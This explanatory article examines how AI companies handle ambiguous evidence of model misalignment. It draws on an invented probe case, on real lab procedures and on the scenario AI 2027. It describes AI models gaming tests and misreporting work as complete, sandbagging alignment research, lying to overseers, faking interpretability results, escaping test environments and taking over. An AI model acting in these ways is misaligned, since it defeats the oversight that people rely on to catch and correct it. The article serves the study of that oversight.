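# Why AI companies overrule safety researchers who hold ambiguous evidence of misalignment

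## What does it mean to sideline a researcher who holds ambiguous evidence?

AI companies employ researchers to check whether a new model behaves as its developers intend. A model is misaligned if it pursues other goals or acts in ways nobody meant it to. Researchers seldom have proof of misalignment. They usually have ambiguous evidence, which is a result that makes misalignment more probable but also has a plausible harmless explanation. Managers then have to decide whether to stop work because of it. Since 2024, a number of employees have left OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, complaining that their employers put speed or products ahead of safety. It is unclear whether those complaints concern ambiguous evidence, and a hypothetical case helps clarify the question.

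### An invented case

Suppose a company has trained a model to write software, and plans to hand it to its own engineers on Monday. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, often before the public gets it and sometimes without any public release.

One of the company's researchers works in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to find out what it represents and why it acts as it does. She has built a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to detect a concept, in this case deception. She runs it on 1,000 transcripts in which the model finished a programming task and then reported on its work, and 40 of them get a high deception score. She reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts) in those 40 and finds nothing odd. But in a dozen of them, the model wrote a program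 that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation, and then reported the task as complete. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training or testing by a route the designers did not intend.

Perhaps the model has learned to hide things from the people who check its work, and will hide worse things once it has more access. Or it may have picked up a bad habit from sloppy tests, and the probe is reacting to something more ordinary, such as the vocabulary of test files. The researcher cannot tell which. She asks for a two-week halt to build a second probe and a set of tasks on which the two explanations predict different results. Her managers read the memo, question her for an hour, and deploy on Monday with extra logging.

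Probes and two-week pauses both have precedents at OpenAI. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring; other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript before deciding whether a human should step in. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. But OpenAI had more evidence than a probe score. In July its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was preliminary evidence that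 a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical level of skill at cyberattack.

The managers in the invented case may have been ignoring a real danger. If the first explanation is true, they gave a deceptive model access to the company's code, and extra logging is weak protection against a model that is good at looking innocent. They also had a schedule and a competitor to worry about, which gave them reasons to prefer the harmless explanation whether or not it was true. Many employees suspect their own executives of similar motives. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. The researchers and employees among them who knew the implications of release said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

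But the managers may also have been right to decline. Probes give false alarms, and a company that halts for two weeks at every unexplained reading will spend much of the year halted. The managers may have known of other tests that the model passed, or of limits on its access that made the worst outcome unlikely. The researcher is also biased, since she built the probe and would like it to have found something. It is hard to say how strong the evidence must be to justify a halt. The outcome will not settle whether the decision was sound, because a manager can ignore a good warning and get lucky, or sensibly set aside a poor one and still see a disaster follow.

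### Where a warning can stop something

Her warning came at one stage in a model's life, but warnings can come at others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the stages into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A warning can stop a training run during research, keep the model from being used inside the company, or prevent its public release. Most of what follows concerns OpenAI because it has set out its rules for these decisions in some detail.

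When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary during a training run, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. Neither measure would have helped the researcher. A high deception score breaches no security boundary, so the 30-minute rule would not apply. The documentation guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express'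 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out.

Internal deployment gets less attention from outsiders, and arguably deserves more. Once a model reaches this stage, OpenAI's employees can give it access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. So a model the public has never seen may already have access to the systems the company uses to build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This has become more urgent because people inside both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their most capable models and use them only internally. If they did, the only decision left would be whether to deploy those models internally, which outsiders watch less closely than public releases.

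The formal checks at this point are patchy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally, but it covers an internal agent only if the agent represents a substantial increase in capability. Outside testing can also come late. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records AI companies' answers on whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One answer was that the tests for scheming, situational awareness and cyber-offence had all come before. Another was that the external tests finished only after staff across the company had started using the model.

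Public release has the most elaborate procedure. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Anthropic's outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Under a policy change Anthropic announced, the Trust has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports since April 2026.

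OpenAI's arrangement may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. For now, the same office makes the final decision on every model the framework covers, including those used only internally. Our researcher's 40 transcripts would have to get past her own managers and then the advisory group before anyone with that authority saw them.

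OpenAI does sometimes act on safety concerns. It cancelled the release of a later version of Astra because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignore instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. This shows that the company will give up a product for safety reasons, but it isn't a good test of how the company treats ambiguous evidence, because it is easy to notice when a model frequently ignores its instructions.

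### Overruling and sidelining

Overruling a warning means deciding against it after hearing it. The managers in the invented case did this fairly decently. They read the memo and asked questions. The researcher still has her probe and her access to the model, and if she finds something in the logs next week, she knows whom to tell.

Sidelining means reducing a person's access, resources, standing or role so that their warnings no longer reach or move a decision. The researcher in this example would be sidelined if, after Monday, her request for computing time to train the second probe sat at the bottom of a queue, the planning meeting for the next model took place without her, and her team moved in the spring into a product group whose head had other priorities. There would then be no second warning for anyone to reject.

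Sidelining takes several forms, and some of them are hard to tell from ordinary management:

- Withheld computing power. Interpretability research on a large model needs a lot of it, and a researcher without it cannot turn an ambiguous result into a clear one. Under the *Preparedness Framework* the leadership that decides on deployment also decides what resources the safety work gets.
- Exclusion from meetings, or from the documents that go to them. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, but a summary after the fact is no seat at the table.
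- Reorganisation. A company can dissolve a team, move it, or give it a new head, all without saying a word about the team's findings. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms at the leadership's choice, so even there a change of view can come about through a change of people.
- Dismissal.
- Restrictions on speech, from confidentiality rules to a quiet instruction not to discuss a result with another team or with an outside evaluator.

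OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 involves the last two, and it shows how hard the label is to apply from outside. OpenAI called the reason a "breach of trust". It said that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports the researchers' different account. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, the researchers also said they feared that the company's messages about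 the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement.

A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and without the details outsiders can't tell whether these dismissals were a pretext. Neither side's account, as ABC News reported it, centers on a particular warning that managers heard and rejected, so even if the researchers were sidelined, they are not known to have been overruled.

A company's motive for sidelining a researcher matters for blame, but less for safety. A reorganisation meant to save money can stop a researcher from influencing a decision just as effectively as one meant to silence a team. In any real case, it is more useful to ask whether the researcher could still have brought the company the next piece of evidence after being overruled.

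Overruling a researcher also leaves more of a record. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to its advisory group and the group's decisions and reasoning. People can then check later who knew what, whereas a queue for computing time leaves no such record.

### Three kinds of warning

The discussion so far has assumed that the researcher is warning about one model. Employees of AI companies also warn about their employer's conduct and about the future of AI in general, and journalists tend to treat all three kinds of warning as the same.

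The researcher's 40 transcripts are ambiguous evidence about one model. Mills reported similar evidence about real models. According to her sources, the most advanced internal models show less and less of their reasoning, and some produce a "cover story" chain of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. A model that writes out less of its reasoning may be hiding something, or it may need fewer written steps to reach the answer. A cover story would be stronger evidence of misalignment, but the sources are anonymous, and the article includes no transcripts or counts that would let a reader judge how the researchers distinguished a cover story from a clumsy explanation. This kind of warning calls for more testing, and the person who raises it can be reasonable and still turn out to be mistaken.

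A documented fault in procedure differs from ambiguous evidence because someone can check it. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got limited access to the live internet through a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Business Today reported that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. According to IT之家, the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The configuration was wrong whatever one believes about the model. But the same incident may well supply ambiguous evidence too, because fixing the network doesn't explain why the model used the gap. It could have been chasing a reward by the nearest available route, or doing something more worrying.

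Companies have built their internal complaint channels mostly for reporting failures to follow company rules. OpenAI's staff can report possible violations of the *Preparedness Framework* or problems with its implementation. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised staff a way to report possible noncompliance anonymously to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. If managers follow every rule and still deploy a model that a researcher distrusts, she has no violation to report.

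Complaints about a company's general carelessness are close to this category, though harder to verify. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his resignation essay, in which Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. In an interview he added that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while it went on training and deploying them. OpenAI says it pauses training or withholds models when it needs to slow down, a position also reported in Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). The dispute is about how OpenAI runs itself, and Robinson's point about hiring would stand even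 if all its models were perfectly aligned.

Other warnings are general forecasts of danger. Balesni posted in September that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month and had previously worked at OpenAI, said that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". The Standard reported both remarks. Such a forecast doesn't identify a particular model, and no two-week test could confirm or refute it, though it may be correct and may be the most important thing the person has to say. A manager can't respond by holding back Monday's deployment unless prepared to hold back every later one on the same grounds.

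Mixing these up leads to bad judgements about real people. The published accounts don't establish that OpenAI fired Balesni for showing that one of its models was dangerous, though it would be easy to infer this because he made his forecast in September and lost his job in October. The accounts don't rule out either a dispute about confidential information or retaliation. Managers can make the same mistake in the other direction. If the researcher with the 40 transcripts has also said in public that she expects AI to end badly, her managers may put the transcripts down to her pessimism and never look at the code.

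## How are the warnings about Agent-4 overruled in AI 2027?

The researcher with the 40 transcripts may never learn whether her model was deceptive. *AI 2027* tells a similar story, but the reader knows the answer from the start. It is a fictional forecast of AI development up to 2030, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for its events, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

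AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge when a committee votes on a model called Agent-4.

### OpenBrain before the memo

OpenBrain is a fictional American company that leads the field and uses each of its models to help build the next. Its main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. By April 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-3, which it keeps in-house. The company's safety team can't check what goals the model has. During honesty training, Agent-3 fabricates data less and less often, which could mean either that it has become more honest or that it has become better at lying.

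OpenBrain's management isn't very worried about this. Its methods seem to work, so it puts the burden of proof "on any naysayers to justify their naysaying." Those who call a model unsafe must make their case, rather than those who call it safe. OpenBrain takes this position five months before the people who are worried have anything definite to report.

OpenBrain also has fewer employees who worry about safety by then. In May a defence contract requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some of the staff who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. The alignment team was already small. In their footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland put 200 OpenBrain employees in the inner circle that knows about the best models in early 2027, with 140 working on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment.

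### What the alignment team finds

Agent-4 arrives in September. It is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. It reasons in what AI 2027 calls neuralese, long strings of numbers that the model passes back to itself instead of words, so nobody can simply read its chain of thought.

AI 2027 tells the reader that Agent-4 is misaligned and willing to scheme against OpenBrain, the company that built it. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. It doesn't try to escape, because someone might notice and because OpenBrain will let it design the next model if it stays put and looks trustworthy. OpenBrain's staff therefore have no dramatic incident to point to and have to work from four kinds of evidence.

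The oddest evidence comes from adding noise, meaning random disturbances, to copies of Agent-4. Noise should make a model worse, but Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks and not at most other tasks. Perhaps it was using some of its ability to sabotage the alignment work, and the noise disrupted the sabotage more than the work. The harmless explanation is that models have unexplained quirks, such as doing better with some prompts than others. A sceptic could add that if you try enough tasks, a few will improve by luck. The result is suspicious mainly because most other tasks didn't improve. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Agent-4 foresaw this kind of test and underperformed on some unrelated tasks that it expected the testers to use for comparison, but it picked the wrong ones. If it had picked the right ones, the harmless explanation would have looked much stronger.

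OpenBrain also has probes trained on examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against humans, and they suggest that copies of Agent-4 often think about AI takeover and deception. But the probes give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that all of these alarms are false. Agent-4 also does alignment research, which requires it to think about how an AI might deceive people. That could explain the alarms that go off during this research, but not those that go off while Agent-4 is working on something else, so the latter are more important evidence.

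Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, raises further alarms, though AI 2027 gives no details of them. The less worried staff reply that red-teaming is also prone to false positives. This is a fair objection, since a model may do something in a contrived situation that it would never do at work. But the tests that Agent-4 passes are no more informative. They are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well. A model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves, is called evaluation awareness.

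Finally, the team has built model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. These provide fairly clear evidence that if a model were scheming, OpenBrain's training wouldn't fix it and its tests wouldn't reveal it. This is the most solid of the four findings, but it leaves open whether Agent-4 is scheming. It does weaken management's argument from April, because if the alignment techniques would appear to work even when they had failed, that appearance is poor evidence of safety.

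The researchers circulate a memo arguing that these anomalies, each of which could be ordinary on its own, together suggest that Agent-4 is working against them. How much stronger the evidence is when combined depends on whether the anomalies are independent. The noise result and many of the probe alarms concern alignment work, so one ordinary explanation might account for most of both, namely that alignment tasks are strange, hard to score and full of talk about deception. That would not explain the alarms during unrelated work. The evidence the characters have is good reason for an urgent investigation, but it is far from proof.

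Their colleagues also reply that Agent-4 could do little harm even if the memo were right, because Agent-3 monitors it inside a secure datacentre. This is the weakest argument in the debate, because Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, and Agent-3, which checks every line of Agent-4's code, is much less intelligent.

### Leadership says no, then the committee does

In a series of tense meetings, the safety team asks OpenBrain to put Agent-4 "on ice" until the team can finish more tests. The team wants to bring back Agent-3 and have it design a new system that people can understand and trust, even if that system is less capable.

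Leadership is interested but objects that all the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause by OpenBrain alone could hand China the lead and with it control over the future. The second objection is weaker against a short pause. If DeepCent kept to its current pace, OpenBrain would still be well ahead after a halt of two or three weeks. The safety team asked for a pause with no end date, and management might have found a fixed term harder to refuse.

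In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, which runs it under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns." The article also reports that Agent-4 has alarming bioweapons abilities and could automate most white-collar jobs. The public is furious for several reasons, and Congress subpoenas executives, officials and members of the alignment team. The White House has several worries, including that a private company has become too powerful. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, where several government employees join company leaders in managing the company. It also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

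Because of the leak, the researchers get a second hearing, and some of the people hearing them have not already turned them down. They ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that if the company keeps trusting it, there is a serious chance that AI will take over.

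The case against the warnings has hardly changed since September. Other researchers and executives say the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is still two months behind. Slowing down would lose OpenBrain its lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

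### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The authors don't say how the company's members and the government's members divided.

OpenBrain then makes some quick fixes, amending the Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave) and retraining Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, and leadership is easily persuaded that it has dealt with the risk. But Agent-4 is as misaligned as before and has become more careful. Retraining a model until the warning signs disappear may remove the misalignment or only the signs of it, and OpenBrain can't tell which it has done. It had the same difficulty with Agent-3's honesty in April, but now it has also lost the anomalies that its researchers were trying to explain.

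Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the researchers keep looking for ways to catch misalignment and to test whether the fixes worked. They get new evidence when weaker models read Agent-4's research and flag some of its statements as lies. When people ask Agent-4 to explain, it claims that the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing answers. The claim is hard to rebut because some of the work really is too complicated. By this stage the company has gone from overruling the researchers to sidelining them, and their more urgent memos join a large pile that it is already ignoring.

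In November OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally after "some debate". Agent-5 is very good at office politics. It makes sure that no evidence appears that would make the committee stop, and it supplies evidence for continuing. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of a fake interpretability tool that returns accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign. Anyone who suspects a trick now sounds like a conspiracy theorist. The committee is also more confident because it earlier concluded that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since.

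By December a few people are warning that Agent-5 is gathering power. Their evidence is again circumstantial. For example, when Agent-5 gives advice, it arguably plays down the case for actions against its interests. Nobody listens, because people remember earlier predictions of AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true, and they dismiss the new doubters as Luddites.

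By mid-2028 the AI safety community is widely mocked, and some of its members have admitted they were wrong. The others get into unproductive arguments. In one example in the footnotes, a doubter objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases and that some of the assumptions look subtly flawed, and the other person answers that the doubter is grasping at straws. One safety case correctly shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. This is reassuring about misuse, but it doesn't address whether Agent-5 has goals of its own. In 2030 a successor to Agent-5 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

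Agent-4's doubters lose influence partly because people treat each month without an incident as evidence that they are wrong. This evidence is weak, because a misaligned model waiting for a good opportunity to act would also cause no incidents in the meantime.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee hears the same case, but two members switch sides and it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, because of public pressure and its own fears.

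OpenBrain doesn't give the researchers everything they wanted, as it keeps Agent-4 running for the time being. It first locks the memory bank that the half a million copies of Agent-4 share, so they can no longer coordinate silently and have to message each other in English over Slack. Agent-4 had already told many lies, and the separated copies have to invent new ones to protect the old ones. The alignment team finds the lies using weaker models, which are fast enough to read all the messages.

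The team then trains a new lie detector on those lies. OpenBrain already had lie detectors, but Kokotajlo and Lifland say these gave so many false positives that companies had ignored them. The new one has the advantage of examples from this model's actual work.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five and reduces groupthink. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its past interpretability research. The copies all use the same simple strategy of saying that the techniques are too complicated for humans. That strategy works in the race ending, but in this ending the questioners are interpretability experts with time to ask follow-up questions, and the copies contradict one another on the details.

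With the help of the lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability. It had hidden its discoveries so that it could use them to align the next model to itself. OpenBrain finally shuts it down once there is enough evidence to convince the company's leadership, which AI 2027 says would be far more than enough for most people.

More readings from the old probes would probably never have settled the matter. The team got its proof by changing the conditions so that a deceptive model and an honest one would behave differently, as the researcher with the 40 transcripts wanted to do with her two-week halt. Both committees in effect chose a middle course between stopping and continuing at full speed. The chief executive's compromise removed the symptoms without producing new evidence, while locking the memory bank did produce new evidence and was less disruptive than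 a shutdown. A safety team that can't get a halt might do well to ask for a measure that would produce new evidence.

During the slowdown, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in English, so people can generally follow its thinking. Like Agent-4, Safer-1 is misaligned, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. It speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so DeepCent starts to catch up. The President protects the American lead by shutting down the projects of the five trailing American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

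### Would it happen like this?

The 6–4 vote is somewhat contrived. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then went back to the branching point and wrote a more hopeful alternative. Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan in an August 2026 interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that they wanted to show where success and failure diverge, and worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

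The race ending, however, would go the same way if the committee had voted 9–1, and leadership had already refused the researchers in September without any committee. Only the slowdown ending depends on a nearly even split. The authors may have been generous in making the vote that close, since they say that most of the people they had talked to at leading AI companies didn't expect to need to slow down at all.

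The two-month gap is more important. DeepCent was about six months behind in mid-2026, and Lifland told AXRP that it is close by the time of the vote because China has stolen the weights of an earlier model, Agent-2. Without the theft, leadership would have had a much weaker excuse for overruling the warnings. But AI 2027 may understate competition among American companies. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it, and Lifland now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely, which he said the authors could probably have foreseen. Such companies wouldn't trust each other, so each would be racing the others as well as China. He also expected a smaller gap between companies' internal models and what the public can see, which might make it harder to keep a model like Agent-4 secret. A close American rival is also easier to deal with than a close Chinese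 one, because the US government can order all its own companies to slow down together.

A company can pause even when it has a close rival. OpenAI had plenty of competition during its 11-day halt in September 2026, but it was responding to a recorded breach, and OpenBrain has no evidence that definite.

The researchers in the story are arguably lucky to have as much evidence as they do. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no memo to overrule. Agent-4 is superhuman at the relevant skills and might not have needed to sabotage or lie very much, and a real company might put less effort into looking, though it might also put in more. On the other hand, the evidence is less clear than it might be because Agent-4 thinks in neuralese. AI 2027 says that if the AIs of 2027 still reason in mostly faithful English,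 misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic. Real models have also been less discreet than Agent-4. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face left no doubt about what they had done, and people have since argued about why they did it.

Filan raised a different doubt, about how much damage the committee's mistake would do. The race ending is a catastrophe because Agent-4 succeeds in making Agent-5 serve it, and Filan suggested that if alignment is so hard for humans, it is probably hard for AIs too. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties were related, but replied that Agent-4 puts in perhaps 1,000 times as much high-quality thinking as human researchers could, and holds back other research to give itself time. This is plausible, but it is a guess about a system that doesn't exist, and if it is wrong, people might have survived the decision to ignore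 the memo.

AI 2027 assumes from the start that Agent-4 is misaligned, which is its biggest limitation as a guide to real disputes. Lifland told AXRP that the team probably made this assumption because misalignment was its median view when it started, and that he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well. Researchers could have written the same memo about a harmless Agent-4 if the probes were prone to false alarms and the noise test result was a fluke. In that case, the six members who voted to continue would look sensible, and the slowdown would have given up most of a lead over China for no benefit. Nobody at the October meeting could have known whether Agent-4 was misaligned or harmless.

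## Why is evidence of misalignment so often ambiguous?

Researchers have to infer what a model wants from its internal activity, the reasoning it writes, its behavior in tests they have built, and what it did when something went wrong. The warning signs they find in each often accompany misalignment but also occur without it, so a worrying result usually has at least one innocent explanation.

### How a deception probe works

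As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe combines the activations from one or more layers into a single score. In the simplest kind, the score is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations from one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers collect examples of honesty and deception and find the w and b that best separate them.

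Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a well-known recipe for training a deception probe in 2025. Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated it at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). Researchers take a list of short factual statements and put each one after an instruction to be honest, and again after an instruction to deceive. They cut off the statement's last few words and record the model's activations just before the cut. The statement is the same both times, so the probe has to learn from whatever the instruction changed inside the model. They then set the probe's threshold so that its false-alarm rate is 1% on the model's answers to ordinary requests.

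Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected it. A company that trusted the original number would have expected to miss at most 4 deceptive answers in 100 but would have missed about 27.

Probes are much worse at detecting lies that a model learned in training, which matter most for misalignment, than lies that a prompt led it to tell. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms with habits they would deny, such as inventing academic citations when answering questions about AI safety or acting on a hidden belief that the user was a woman. The researchers used written reasoning to check that the models knew what they were hiding, then asked them about these habits, along with control questions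 they had no reason to lie about. They scored the probe by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.85 when prompts had led ordinary models to lie, and 0.52 on the model organisms. At 0.52, a probe flags lies only four percentage points more often than honest answers. Some of the drop may come from wrong labels, since a model can deny a habit without being aware of it at that moment.

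False alarms are also more common outside the original test. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) ran two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on honest text that resembled deception, including sarcasm, a game that allowed only wrong answers, and a deceptive line that the model had to translate or recite like an actor in rehearsal. The probes often fired anyway. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Probes trained on a narrow set of examples seem to rely on style, such as hedging and shorter answers. More varied training examples helped. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend matching the probe to a specific type of deception, but a company would then have to know in advance which type it faces.

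The most encouraging results come from the research group FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 163,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models with planted goals. The probes separated false denials from true ones well on five of the eight. Seven of the models came from Cooney and colleagues. The FAR.AI team trained the eighth to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of those denials with a 2% false-alarm rate.

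With free-tier users, however, the same model behaved normally. It still denied having the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of these denials at a 2% false-alarm rate, no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the probe correctly classified most of the denials as sincere, but a safety team that tested only the free version would have cleared a model with a hidden goal.

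Published summaries can also make a probe sound more useful than it is. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, which is close to perfect. But it caught only 56.8% of the runs containing falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Even at the 2% rate, a harmless run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent.

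Other interpretability tools have similar trouble. Some researchers break a model's activity into features and label each with the concept it seems to represent. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that features labelled as deception rarely activated even when models were clearly lying strategically. Either the labels were wrong, or the lying depended on activity spread too widely for any one feature to capture.

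### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 10% of models like the one under test are misaligned, and that a probe fires on 90% of misaligned models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be misaligned and 90 of those would set off the probe. If it also fires on 5% of the 900 harmless models, there are 45 false alarms, so 90 of the 135 alarms are genuine, or 67%. If it fires on 30% of the harmless models, there are 270 false alarms, and only 90 of 360 are genuine, or 25%. In general, with a prior probability p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

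P(misaligned, given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Whether a 25% chance of misalignment is enough to halt a deployment depends on how harmful it would be to deploy a misaligned model compared with halting a safe one. But two people who agree on the prior and the probe's sensitivity can still reach very different conclusions if they disagree about its false positive rate, f.

In the invented case, the researcher's probe gave high scores to 40 of 1,000 transcripts, or 4%. If it gives high scores to 1% of similar honest transcripts, a harmless model should have produced about ten, and 40 is far too many to be chance. If the rate is 4%, 40 is the expected number for a harmless model. If her managers had asked which rate was right, she probably couldn't have told them.

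Nobody knows the true false-alarm rate for a new frontier model. To measure it, researchers would need cases they could confidently label as honest or deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the field lacks such cases for strategic deception, where a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. A model organism that denies the habit researchers trained into it might be lying, or it might be repeating a trained response that involves no belief. To show that it is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, and Cooney and colleagues point out that doing so is already a form of lie detection.

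The 1% threshold doesn't solve this, because it comes from ordinary requests and safety teams are most interested in unusual ones. Results from older models may not carry over either, because each model has its own activations and needs its own probe. The f in the calculation is a rate for whole models, so estimating it directly would take a large number of frontier models known to be harmless. There are few frontier models, and none is known to be harmless.

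*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective that had been planted in it. A team that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model through an API did not. This is a reason to give more weight to a search by someone with inside access. But the organisers of a game know the answer and can tell the teams whether they have found it. A researcher searching a new model may never learn whether she missed a hidden objective, or whether the one she thinks she found is real.

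More access isn't always enough either. In their own experiments on four large language models, Goyal and colleagues found that access to one hidden layer made a crucial difference to lie detection, while further layers mattered much less. Extra access did not always help the probe detect kinds of lie it had not seen in training.

### Several warning signs may be one

Several anomalies, as in the memo about Agent-4, add up to strong evidence only if they have separate causes. Suppose the prior probability that a model is misaligned is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A probe that fires on 90% of misaligned models and 30% of harmless ones multiplies the odds by 3, so one alarm raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. Two further independent alarms would raise the probability to 50% and then 75%. But if one innocent cause sets off all three alarms whenever it sets off any, the second and third add nothing and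 the probability stays at 25%.

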